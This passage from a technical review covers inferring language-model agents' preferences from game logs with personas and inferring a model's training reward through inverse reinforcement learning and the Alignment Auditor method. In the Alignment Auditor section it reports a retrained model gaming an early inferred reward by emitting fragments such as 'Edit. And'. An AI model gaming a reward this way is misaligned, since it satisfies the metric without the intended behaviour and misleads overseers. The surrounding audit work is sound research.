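P(a) = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · p_full(a) + ω · p_one(a)] + ε / 11

Here p_full is the softmax probability for an agent that plans to the end of the game, and p_one is the softmax probability for an agent that looks one round ahead. Both include the repetition bias. The parameters' effects cannot always be separated. At δ = 0 the full planner also ignores the future, so ω no longer affects the choices and cannot be inferred from any log.

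### One low contribution, three explanations

Suppose an agent and a partner can each contribute tokens to a common project over two rounds. Each token returns 0.6 to its contributor and gives 0.8 to the other player, so the contributor loses 0.4 on each one. For every token the agent contributes in the first round, the partner contributes an extra quarter of a token in the second.

For an agent that cares only about money and has an altruism of 0.3, giving a token in the first round is immediately worth −0.4 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = −0.04. The partner's response in the second round adds 0.25 × (0.8 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.11. The total is 0.07, so the agent gives. The first column of the table shows that it would keep its tokens if it were selfish, looked only one step ahead or discounted the future heavily.

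| Agent | Partner responds weakly | Partner copies the agent fully | Last round, giving costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism 0.3, plans ahead | +0.07 | +0.40 | +0.17 |
| Altruism 0, plans ahead | −0.20 | +0.40 | −0.10 |
| Altruism 0.3, looks one step ahead | −0.04 | −0.04 | +0.17 |
| Altruism 0.3, discount factor 0.2 | −0.02 | +0.05 | +0.17 |

The other two columns separate the explanations. A selfish planner gives to a partner who copies it, because the partner will give money back, while the one-step agent does not give. The last round has no future rounds to plan for, so only the selfish agent holds back. Abels and colleagues vary the partner, the number of rounds and the returns to tell these explanations apart.

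Some of the differences are small. At a choice precision of 20, the discounting agent is only 2.6 times as likely to give a copying partner all ten tokens as to give none. The analyst therefore needs to observe many choices, as well as varied ones.

### Why the weights have a fixed scale

Abels and colleagues require that θ_m + |θ_eq| + θ_env = 1. Without this constraint, doubling every weight and halving the precision would leave the choices unchanged. Helzner removed the same ambiguity by fixing the ends of the utility scale.

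The choices can reveal only the altruism and two exchange rates. One of these rates, θ_env / θ_m, is the number of tokens the agent would give up for one environmental unit. The weights should therefore be read relative to one another. For example, an agent that cares equally about money and equality has a weight of 1/2 on each. If it comes to care just as much about the environment, all three weights become 1/3. Its money weight falls, although it still trades tokens against the earnings gap at the same rate.

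The constraint removes only this ambiguity. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation may not uniquely separate an agent's preferences from how it makes decisions.

### Three games and 24 personas

The first game is a public goods game like the one above, except that contributions can also help or harm the environment. The second is a collective-risk dilemma, in which both players may lose part of what they kept if their joint contribution falls below a threshold. The third is a common-pool resource dilemma, in which both players draw from a shared stock that regrows but collapses if they take too much.

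Each game has 500 randomly chosen scenarios of one to five rounds. The partner is a script that follows a fixed rule, such as copying the agent's previous action, and the prompt includes the rule. The agents were three open-weight models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. In every game and under every persona, each model played 100 scenarios ten times and the other 400 once. The repetitions help separate random choice from preference.

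A persona is a paragraph in the prompt that describes what the agent cares about. The 24 personas combine four attitudes to money (concern for the agent's own, the other player's, both equally or neither), three to inequality (liking, dislike or indifference) and two to the environment (concern or no concern). Abels and colleagues convert each persona into intended weights by dividing the total weight equally among its motives. One persona has no motives and therefore no intended weights. A control condition uses no persona.

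Because the partner's rule is known and the log contains every action, a program can compute the likelihood of any candidate parameters by working out the value of each option under them and multiplying the probabilities of the logged actions. Abels and colleagues then sample from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo, separately for each model, persona and game.

### How well the estimates match the personas

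The correlation between estimated and intended weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma. These figures pool all four preference parameters and include many extreme personas, which are the easiest to tell apart. The next table gives averages over the three games and three models.

| Parameter | Intended | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
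| Inequality weight | −1 | −0.988 |
| Inequality weight | −0.5 | −0.270 |
| Inequality weight | 1 | 0.982 |
| Altruism | 0 | 0.052 |
| Altruism | 1 | 0.929 |
| Money weight | 0 | 0.085 |
| Money weight | 1/3 | 0.471 |
| Money weight | 1/2 | 0.484 |
| Money weight | 1 | 0.984 |

The estimates are almost exact at the extremes, but their averages for intended money weights of 1/3 and 1/2 are nearly the same. For personas with three motives, an estimate of 0.471 means that money counted almost as much as the other two motives together, when it should have counted half as much.

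The same persona can also have different weights in different games. For the environment-only persona, the average environmental weight was 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.879 in the public goods game and 0.423 in the common-pool dilemma. Abels and colleagues list three possible reasons for such departures: the models may turn the instruction into different priorities, the game may not distinguish the weights well, or the formula may describe the choices badly.

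Some decisions in the common-pool game carry no information about environmental concern. If the stock is full at 25 units, regrows by 10 and the partner extracts 2, the agent can extract up to 8 without lowering the stock. A parameter recovery test could show whether this explains the estimate of 0.423. If agents simulated with an environmental weight of 1 got estimates near 1 in the same scenarios, the game would not be the cause. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports such a test.

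The reported evidence is that the full model predicted choices in held-out scenarios better than two restricted versions. One fixed the preferences at their intended values and fitted only the behavioural parameters. The other fitted the preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning and choice. The departures from the intended weights therefore reflect something systematic in the language models' behaviour, though not necessarily different preferences, because a fitted weight can also compensate for a mistake in the formula.

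### Do the estimates carry over to other tasks?

The models also took 15 one-off choice tests, ten of which are established tests from economics and psychology. These include dividing money with a passive recipient and giving up money for an environmental cause. Abels and colleagues fitted the same utility function to the answers.

Without a persona, all three models appeared to weight the other person's money about as much as their own in the tests, but their estimated altruism was close to zero in every game. Their environmental weights were also high in the tests and much lower in the games. Planning cannot fully explain these differences, because even in the final rounds of the games the models kept more for themselves than their test results implied.

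The environmental gap is harder to interpret than the altruism gap. In the tests, tokens went to an unnamed environmental organisation or to the retirement of emission permits, while the games used abstract environmental units. A model could reasonably weight these differently. Tokens for another player are more comparable across the two settings, although the recipient in the tests was passive and the partner in the games was also earning money.

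Estimates carried over better between games. For most of the weights, the estimates from one game correlated with those from another about as strongly as the intended weights did, and sometimes more strongly. This test is fairly easy, because an agent told to make earnings as unequal as possible will probably try to do so in every game. Agents without a persona differ much less from one another. Sun and colleagues found that one of these, Grok 4, went from the boldest model to the most cautious when the task changed.

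Abels and colleagues also used all the parameters fitted in one game to predict choices in another, without refitting. In most cases this predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as assuming an almost perfect planner with the intended preferences. Parameters fitted in the collective-risk dilemma transferred best for all three models. Outperforming the almost perfect planner on predicted probabilities is less impressive, because it gives nearly zero probability to every action except the one it ranks highest and is penalised heavily whenever the agent chooses another. A stricter comparison would keep the intended preferences and transfer only the behavioural parameters.

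### Does a persona count as a true value?

In a recovery test on the simulated gambler, r = 0.9 is the true value because the program uses that number to make its choices. A persona prompt does not set a parameter in this way. One such prompt describes the model as caring strongly about both its own material well-being and the environment. Abels and colleagues assign this persona weights of 1/2 and 1/2, which makes one environmental unit worth exactly one token on their scale, but the prompt does not state that exchange rate. If the model behaves as though a unit were worth half a token, its behaviour is still consistent with the prompt, and an estimator that returns this value is not in error.

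Lu, Yuan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Asking*, argue that even a number written into a program should be tested before it is treated as ground truth. They built scripted players for a shooting game, with four traits such as the tendency to collect rewards. They accepted a trait only if raising it produced a steady change in a behaviour not used to define it, left the behaviours linked to other traits unchanged, and had a larger effect than the variation between random seeds.

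An analyst can apply the same three conditions to personas. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) checked the first condition in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* They gave Llama-3.3-70B eight personas with different attitudes to risk and had it choose among nine locations, where reward and danger increased together from one location to the next. A risk parameter fitted to the choices rose in the intended order. The three personas they kept had averages of 0.33, 0.70 and 1.40, and the model's value without a persona was 0.65. Their prompts described attitudes without giving target numbers, so they could check only the order.

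The second condition is harder to meet. In the one-off tests of Abels and colleagues, personas with no concern for the environment still had an average environmental weight of 0.209, compared with 0.029 in the games. Training an attitude into a model instead of prompting for it can also have side effects. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports one set of results in which a score for risk aversion rose from 0.529 to 0.951 after training, but a score on questions about myopia also rose, from 0.329 to 0.703.

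Even when all three conditions hold, a particular log may not reveal the trait. In the standard levels of the shooting game, rewards appeared only when a player destroyed enemies, so a player who wanted rewards but rarely fought looked much like one who was indifferent to them. GPT-5.6-sol estimated this trait from the game records, and its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the true values. On a level that supplied rewards directly, the correlation was 0.92. Lu and colleagues also recorded the options a player declined, because actions alone don't show whether a player didn't want a reward or never had the chance to take it.

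A persona is therefore good evidence of which way a parameter should move, and sometimes of how several agents should rank on it. It provides a true value only when the aim is to infer which instruction the agent received. Stating the exchange rate in the prompt would make the persona more exact, but the model could still apply the rate badly.

### What would make the likelihood intractable

Abels and colleagues could compute their likelihood because the prompt specified how the partner would act. If the agent doesn't know how its partner will act, it needs beliefs about this, and those beliefs affect its choices as much as its preferences do.

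Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had language models play an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was an algorithm that adapted to the employee's expectations. GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 per round with an ordinary prompt and 27.8 when the prompt first asked it to predict the employer's choice. The payoffs were the same in both conditions, so an analyst who left beliefs out of the model of the agent could easily mistake the change in behaviour for a change in its preferences.

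The likelihood can be tractable even when an agent's choices depend on its beliefs. Sohail and colleagues used models in which beliefs follow a fixed rule from both sides' past choices, so a program can recompute them by replaying the log, as it can for a player learning about a two-armed bandit. The likelihood can also be tractable when the agent acts on a random draw from its beliefs. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) models a language-model agent that draws one hypothesis about its opponent from its current beliefs and plays the best response to it. If the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its partner copies and a 40% chance that its partner never gives, and it gives only to a copier, then it gives with probability 0.6. The analyst can multiply these probabilities across rounds as long as the agent makes a fresh draw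 each round from beliefs that depend only on the public record.

The difficulty begins when an agent's private conclusions affect its later beliefs. Suppose an agent that has decided its partner is a copier interprets the next round's actions differently from one that has decided otherwise. If an agent settles on one of five hypotheses in each of 20 rounds, there are about 9.5 × 10¹³ possible private histories, each leading to its own beliefs. As with the arrow learner, a program cannot in general merge these histories.

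Planning takes more computation when the agent's partner adapts, because the agent has to account for how each action will change the partner's beliefs and behaviour. If the partner is another language model, even predicting its response may take many model runs.

It is also uncertain how closely a language model's actions follow its beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect what the model had inferred about its opponent's type. The probes were least accurate when the inference took three steps instead of one or two, yet the larger models chose the best response most often in that case. A simulator that always derives actions from beliefs would not reproduce this pattern.

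If the simulator is the language model itself, the likelihood is also intractable because it requires a sum over possible reasoning traces, which the logs don't record. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) approximates such a sum by training a second model to reconstruct the reasoning from the answer. In the games of Abels and colleagues, the sum can at least be taken separately for each round, because the prompt for each new round leaves out the model's earlier explanations.

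Better records and a suitable choice of game can avoid some of these problems. Okada and colleagues asked both players to predict each other's choice before every joint decision, which records beliefs that would otherwise be hidden. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) points out that choices in many games don't show how many steps of "I think that you think" reasoning a player uses, and constructs games that can distinguish up to ten steps.

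### Estimators that come close

No published study appears to have trained a neural posterior or likelihood estimator on the choices of a language-model agent run under known settings, though several come close.

*Testing, not presuming, adequacy* uses neural posterior estimation on a simulated market for second-hand luxury goods. A language model wrote shopping profiles for twelve types of buyer, and a conventional program then drew purchases from those profiles. The paper estimates that program's settings, such as how strongly buyers concentrate on their favourite brands. The language model never ran during the simulations, so the posterior does not describe its decisions. The paper also cites Larooij and Törnberg's 2025 review of social simulations with language models, which found no simulation-based inference in the studies it covered. In *G-Sim* (2025), a language model writes the simulator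 but is not the agent under study, and neural posterior estimation fits the simulator's parameters from 1,000 runs.

*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) trains classifiers on simulated players that follow four simple strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move, and then applies the classifiers to logs of language models in repeated games. Because they are trained on these scripted players, the classifiers can only describe a language model as a mixture of strategies it may not use. The paper recommends separately examining predictions with a confidence below 0.9.

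The experiment closest in form is in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), which trained a classifier on 145,090 posts and comments by language-model agents to identify which of 43 personas had written each one. The classifier was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for random guessing. It outputs a probability for each persona and trains on the same loss as neural posterior estimation, so it is in effect a posterior estimator for a parameter with 43 possible values. But it reads text, where a persona's favourite subjects may identify it, and a number between 0 and 10 does not provide that clue.

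### A proposal for training one

We propose using the language model itself as the simulator, in games with adaptive partners and private reasoning.

1. Write prompts that state exchange rates as numbers, for example that one environmental unit is worth 0.4 tokens. Draw the numbers θ from a prior, and vary the wording so that the network does not learn the quirks of one phrase.
2. Run the model in varied scenarios against partners whose rules it does not know.
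3. Keep the public record of each game and discard the reasoning.
4. Train a network on these records.
5. Test recovery and calibration on settings, wordings and scenarios that the network has not seen.

For neural likelihood estimation, the network can be an ordinary classifier with eleven outputs, one for each action. It receives the settings θ and the public history hₜ, meaning the scenario and everything both players have done so far, and it predicts the agent's next action aₜ. The log-likelihood of a whole log is then approximately:

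log P(D | θ) ≈ Σ_t log q(aₜ | hₜ, θ)

The network does not need the agent's beliefs or reasoning as input. Across training runs with the same settings and public history, the agent's private beliefs and reasoning traces vary. The loss is lowest when the network predicts how often each action occurred across those runs, which averages over the hidden beliefs and traces. The network does need the full history, because earlier actions carry information about the agent's private state. The likelihood needs no separate term for the partner's actions, provided that the partner responds only to the public record and not to θ directly.

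For neural posterior estimation, a summary network would take all the games played under one setting as input and output a distribution over θ. Each setting would then supply one training example rather than one per decision, so neural likelihood estimation looks like the better choice when compute limits the number of runs.

The method needs a large but not unrealistic amount of computing. Abels and colleagues' design required about 315,000 games, with 1,400 for each of 225 combinations of model, condition and game. The same number would cover 5,000 settings of a single model, with 63 games for each. An analyst could reduce the number of real runs by training the network first on a simple imitation of the agent, then correcting it with a smaller set of real runs. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) fits formulas with 2 to 12 parameters to real decisions by language models, and such a formula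 can produce millions of games with little computing. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) develops a method for adapting a network trained on one version of a simulator to another, using a limited number of new simulations. The same method might help when a developer replaces the language model, since the old network may not describe the new model.

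The posterior would be a distribution over instructions, even for an agent that received none. An estimate of 0.4 tokens per environmental unit would mean that the agent plays like a copy of itself instructed to use that rate. The analyst would still have to check that the resemblance holds in games outside the training set.

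## Inferring the reward a language model was trained on

A prompt influences a language model during use. Developers also shape the model beforehand with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that score well on a reward function more likely. Outsiders seldom see this function, so they would have to infer it from the model's outputs. Even an unlimited number of outputs would only partly identify it.

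### Two rewards, one behaviour

A robot starts at a depot and has to reach an exit. It can go there directly or through a workshop, where it can also wait. Its discount factor is 0.9. The table gives two possible reward functions.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Depot to exit | 6 | 6 |
| Depot to workshop | 0 | 18 |
| Workshop to exit | 10 | −10 |
| Waiting in the workshop | 0 | −2 |

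The direct route is worth 6 under both the original and the shaped reward. The route through the workshop is worth 9 under both, since 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under the original reward and 18 + 0.9 × (−10) = 9 under the shaped one. Once in the workshop, leaving at once is worth more than waiting one step under both rewards (10 against 9 under the original, −10 against −11 under the shaped one). The robot therefore goes through the workshop and leaves it at once under either reward, even though the reward for leaving is positive in the original and negative in the shaped version.

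The second reward comes from the first by potential-based shaping:

shaped reward = original reward + γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Here γ is the discount factor, and the potential Φ is any function of the state that is zero at the exit. In the example it is 20 in the workshop and 0 elsewhere. Whatever the robot gains on entering a state, it loses on leaving, so the total for any plan changes only by the potential of the starting state, which is the same for all plans. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that this kind of shaping never changes which policy is optimal, and that no other change to the reward, apart from rescaling, preserves the optimal policy in every environment.

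Developers use shaping to speed up learning, and Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs to bonuses that lack this form. For example, if the robot could return to the depot without penalty and earned a bonus of 18 on every visit to the workshop, it would go back and forth between the two forever.

The ambiguity remains even when the agent chooses imperfectly, because shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), and softmax probabilities depend only on differences in value.

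Different rewards can explain the same behaviour, a problem that predates these methods for language models. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out that a constant reward fits any behaviour because it makes every action optimal. They also describe how Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell dealt with the ambiguity in 2000, by finding the set of rewards under which the observed policy is optimal and picking the one that most clearly favours that policy over the alternatives. But the other rewards in the set fit the behaviour equally well.

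### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats two rewards as equivalent for a given kind of data if they would produce the same data. The table lists the changes to a reward that we could not detect even with unlimited data of each kind.

| Data | Undetectable changes to the reward |
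|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Softmax choices with known precision | Shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes while keeping its average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for unreachable steps |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of episodes | Rewards for impossible steps |
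| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Rewards for impossible steps, overall scale and, in some environments, more |

A judge who makes mistakes can reveal more about the size of a reward gap than one who never does. If a judge with a precision of 1 prefers one fragment to another 73% of the time, the preferred fragment's total reward is higher by about 1. An error-free judge would always prefer that fragment, whether the gap was 0.1 or 10. Inferring the gap this way works only if the judge's mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly.

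Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the analyst will use the reward. Suppose an action leads to X or Y with equal probability. Rewards of 10 for X and 0 for Y average 5, and so do rewards of 100 and −90. The agent's choices in this environment can't distinguish the two sets of rewards, and either is good enough for planning in it. But if X becomes 90% likely, the averages become 9 and 81. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can imply any average. Their proof assumes that rewards may depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

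### Several environments or discount factors

Cao and colleagues describe the ambiguity with a single formula. Their agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for choosing randomly, weighted by λ, which leads to a softmax policy π. Every reward that fits this policy has the form:

f(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

T gives the transition probabilities, and v(s) is the value of being in state s. Any choice of v gives a reward that fits perfectly, so a policy over 100 states leaves 100 numbers undetermined. The formula does not separate an action's immediate reward from the value of the state it leads to.

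The two rewards produced identical behaviour in the patient robot, but the behaviour of an agent with a different discount factor can distinguish them. Suppose a second, less patient robot has a discount factor of 0.5. Under the original reward, the route through the workshop is worth 5 to this robot, so it goes straight to the exit for 6. Under the shaped reward, waiting in the workshop forever gives a total reward of −4 and leaving gives −10, so the robot enters the workshop and stays there.

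Cao and colleagues prove that two such agents can determine the reward up to an added constant. The agents must have the same reward, and the analyst must know their policies, discount factors, transition probabilities and λ. The two settings must also differ enough that no change in one agent's values, other than adding a constant, can be offset by a change in the other's. This last condition fails if actions never affect the next state, because a bonus for being in a particular state then never influences a choice, whatever the discount factor. Settings that differ only slightly can satisfy the condition but still be of little use, because small errors in the estimated policies then cause large errors in the inferred reward.

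*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three agents and to agents that differ only in their discount factors. An analyst who can design environments, like the one choosing planning trees, may not need many of them. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states, if the analyst can observe the agent in any environment she chooses.

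### Goals or irrationality?

All these results assume that the analyst knows how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption and describes an agent by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that maps any reward to a policy. The analyst sees only the policy p(R), which any reward can explain given a suitable planner.

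Three explanations of the robot's route are trivial to construct. Its reward may always be zero, with a planner that always returns this route. It may earn 1 for each action it takes and 0 for any other, and always pick the action with the highest immediate reward. Or it may lose 1 for each action it takes and always pick the action with the lowest immediate reward.

The robot's behaviour fits the sensible explanation, that it is rewarded for leaving through the workshop and plans well. It also fits equally well if the reward has the opposite sign and the planner seeks the worst outcome instead of the best. The two minus signs cancel in every environment and at every discount factor, so the second robot would not help tell these explanations apart.

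A preference for simple explanations probably would not rule out such oddities. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. One short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, turns any explanation into the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. The three trivial explanations consist of the policy and a few short instructions, so they are close to this minimum. A realistic account of a person's goals and biases is probably longer, because it contains information that the behaviour does not. Taking the mirror image of any account adds only two minus signs. These arguments are partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable.

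No log can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, notes that the choice between them doesn't matter for prediction. But it matters a great deal to someone who wants to advance the agent's goals or know whether they are dangerous, because the mirror-image explanation gives the opposite answer.

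To get around this ambiguity, every method in this report assumes something about the planner. A softmax rule with positive choice precision already excludes the mirror image, because it makes the agent more likely to choose better options. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and observe that people make them about one another and often agree on them. The assumptions can allow for some irrationality. Owain Evans and others have inferred preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. They could do this because they considered only a few kinds of planner.

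With a language model, the analyst may also have evidence from outside its behaviour. A training reward is a program that somebody ran, and if the analyst knows that the training algorithm pushed that reward up, they can rule out the same reward with its sign flipped. They cannot tell from the model's outputs alone whether the finished model pursues the reward.

### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) tried to infer a training reward they had chosen themselves. They trained models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters to continue prompts from a collection that often provokes toxic text. The reward was the negative of a toxicity classifier's score, and a penalty kept each model close to a frozen reference model. On a fixed set of high-risk prompts, the baseline models wrote toxic continuations 12% to 26% of the time. After training, most did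 so no more than 2% of the time.

The log consists of pairs of outputs for the same prompt, one from the trained model (o⁺) and one from the baseline (o⁻). A frozen network turns each output into a list of numbers φ(o), and the inferred reward is a weighted sum of them, θ · φ(o). The likelihood uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is softmax for two options:

P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · θ · (φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻))))

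The analyst fixes the temperature parameter α, which acts as a choice precision, and infers the weights θ.

The pairs carry information about the reward because of the penalty. Treating each prompt as a one-step problem, and replacing Cao and colleagues' bonus for randomness with a penalty for leaving the baseline, gives for a fully trained model:

R(o) = λ · log(P_trained(o | prompt) / P_baseline(o | prompt)) + v(prompt)

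If the trained model is four times as likely as the baseline to write one output and half as likely to write another, the two outputs' rewards differ by λ · log 8, or about 2.1λ. The unknown v(prompt) cancels because both outputs answer the same prompt. A classifier that learns to distinguish the trained model's outputs from the baseline's therefore learns differences in reward, much as in ratio estimation. But real training doesn't reach this optimum, and the classifier also learns any other change that training caused, such as shorter or blander text.

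Bou and colleagues approximate the posterior by variational inference, which adjusts the parameters of a simple distribution to bring it as close to the posterior as possible, instead of sampling from the posterior. They use an independent normal distribution for each weight. They split the pairs into five rounds and use the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. They measure contraction by the log-determinant, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances, so a lower number means a narrower posterior.

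| | Llama-3.2-1B, one round | Llama-3.2-1B, five rounds | Llama-3.1-8B, five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model's output identified | 76.0% | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| AUROC for toxic single texts | 0.795 | 0.832 | 0.916 |
| Calibration error, pairs | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.046 |
| Calibration error, single texts | 0.102 | 0.094 | 0.052 |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 | −1,285 |

On a second task, with a reward for helpfulness, the method identified the trained model's output in about 73% of pairs.

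Bou and colleagues then retrained the baseline Llama-3.2-1B with the inferred reward. Toxicity fell about as much with the posterior mean from the second to fifth rounds as it had with the true reward. With the mean from the first round, the model learned to game the reward by writing fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words.

### Is the narrower posterior a better one?

Llama-3.2-1B's internal states have 2,048 dimensions, so with one weight per dimension, the fall in the log-determinant from −196 to −897 amounts to only a 29% fall in the typical variance. The 8-billion-parameter model has 4,096 dimensions, so its log-determinant adds up twice as many terms. If the prior variance was 1 for both models, the typical posterior variance was 0.73 for the larger model and 0.65 for the smaller one, so the posterior narrowed less for the larger model's weights. Bou and colleagues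 nevertheless take the larger model's lower log-determinant as a sign that its reward is easier to identify.

Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the pairs are processed in one round or five. If both analyses of Llama-3.2-1B used the same pairs, the entire gap between them comes from the approximation. If the single round used only a fifth of the pairs, some of the narrowing reflects extra data, but the narrowing still did not help identify the trained model's outputs.

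A posterior can also narrow around the wrong reward, and three of the method's assumptions make this possible.

An approximation that ignores correlations between weights can be overconfident about each weight. Suppose profanity and insults nearly always occur together, so the data determine the sum of their weights but not each weight separately. If the correct posterior gives each weight a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of −0.95 between them, the best approximation without correlations gives each a standard deviation of 0.31. Its 90% intervals would contain the true weight only 39% of the time. For normal posteriors, the log-determinant of the approximation's covariance is never higher than that of the correct posterior. The approximation does not understate the uncertainty about the sum, however. Forecasts for ordinary texts depend mostly on the sum, so they could be well calibrated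 even when the intervals for individual weights are too narrow.

This approximation is also avoidable. The likelihood is explicit, and a one-step problem doesn't require planning for each reward, so the analyst can sample from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo and compare the samples with the approximation. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) reduces the computation needed for such sampling, even for agents that plan. Its method proposes values for actions and calculates the reward from them, which is much easier than planning from a reward to values. For the patient robot, going to the workshop has a value of 9 and being there has a value of 10, so the reward for the step is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. Bajgar and colleagues report that their method captured the posterior better than an earlier variational method.

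The fixed temperature α affects how informative each pair seems. The likelihood depends only on the product of α and the weights θ, so the data can't determine the scale of the weights. The grid walker's terrain penalties could at least be measured relative to the penalty for taking a step. For example, if a single weight has a prior variance of 1, and there are 100 pairs whose outputs differ by 0.2 on its feature, with the trained model's output higher about half the time, the posterior variance is roughly 1 / (1 + α²). Raising α from 1 to 3 lowers this variance from 0.5 to 0.1, so the contraction rises from 0.5 to 0.9 with the same data. The formula for a fully trained model suggests matching α to the training penalty, which an outside auditor may not know.

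**Missing features** cannot receive any weight. If the true reward penalised insults but the features recorded only profanity and length, more pairs would make the weight on profanity more precise but never reveal the penalty on insults. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear reward on frozen features is restrictive and that weak features can hide what a model was trained for. Their toxicity classifier is a neural network, so a true θ may not exist.

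The paper's other checks are inconclusive. It reports a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty about a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data, and treats this as evidence that the method can detect unfamiliar inputs. For a linear reward, however, the variance is Σ σ_j² · φ_j(o)², where σ_j² is the variance of weight j. This variance grows with the size of the features, so much of the correlation would appear even if the method returned the prior unchanged.

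The paper's accuracy and its mean squared error (Brier score) cannot describe the same forecasts for the same pairs. The forecaster picks the wrong output in 24.8% of pairs, and each wrong pick has a squared error of at least 0.25, so the Brier score must be at least 0.062. The paper reports 0.053. These calibration figures measure whether the forecasts of preferences are reliable, not whether the intervals for θ contain the right values.

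Retraining is the strongest evidence because optimisation pushes a model towards outputs unlike those in the log, and a flawed reward is most likely to fail on such outputs. The first round's reward failed this way, and later rounds' rewards did not. But retraining used only the posterior mean, so it did not test the posterior's width. By Skalse and colleagues' argument, success shows only that the inferred reward is good enough for this use, and a reward that penalised profanity and incoherence might have done as well.

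Recovery tests would be more informative. The analyst could first test the approximation by running the method on preferences simulated from the Bradley–Terry formula. The analyst could then train copies of a model on rewards that combine toxicity and, say, length in known proportions, and check whether the method recovers those proportions. The second test would also test the features and the temperature.

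### Learning the likelihood from agents with known rewards

An analyst can also estimate the likelihood from agents whose rewards are known. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, consider the case where she has little behaviour data from the agent of interest but plenty from these other agents. Their example is a new doctor whose colleagues recorded the aims of their treatments. The method, kernel-density Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, estimates the probability of an action under a candidate reward by averaging over the known agents, giving more weight to those whose rewards are close to the candidate.

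Suppose one agent has a reward weight of 0.4 and takes a shortcut 30% of the time, and another has a reward weight of 0.8 and takes it 90% of the time. With a normal kernel and a bandwidth of 0.2, the averaging weights for a candidate reward weight of 0.5 are 0.88 and 0.32. The estimated probability of the shortcut is (0.88 × 0.3 + 0.32 × 0.9) / (0.88 + 0.32), or 46%. The bandwidth works like a soft version of the tolerance in ABC. The full method also averages over similar states and actions, so it can handle continuous ones. The analyst doesn't have to specify how the agents plan, but must assume that the new agent plans as the known ones do.

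Mandyam and colleagues prove that with unlimited data from both sources, the posterior concentrates on the rewards that would produce the same behaviour as the true one. This does not identify the true reward itself, and the prior still determines which rewards in that group are more probable. The proof requires the known rewards to cover the range of possible rewards, and it does not establish how quickly the posterior narrows.

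The coverage condition is hard to meet. In one experiment, on a grid of four cells, the true reward was 1 in the last cell and 0 elsewhere. There were two sets of known agents, one with a reward only in the first cell and the other with a reward only in the second. With normal kernels and ordinary distances, the estimated likelihood depends only on the difference between the first two cells' rewards, so the formula should return the prior for the other two cells. Mandyam and colleagues nevertheless report a posterior concentrated around the true reward. That concentration must come from something else, such as an implementation detail.

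On a grid of 25 cells, each with its own reward, the posterior mean would send an agent to the correct corner but was wrong in some other cells. Kernel estimates deteriorate quickly as parameters are added, so Mandyam and colleagues switched to rewards defined by a few weights. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features. With fewer than 1,000 observed decisions, policies based on the inferred rewards usually earned at least as much true reward as those from a variational method, and often more. This comparison measures how useful the inferred rewards are, and different rewards that lead to the same policy would score equally well.

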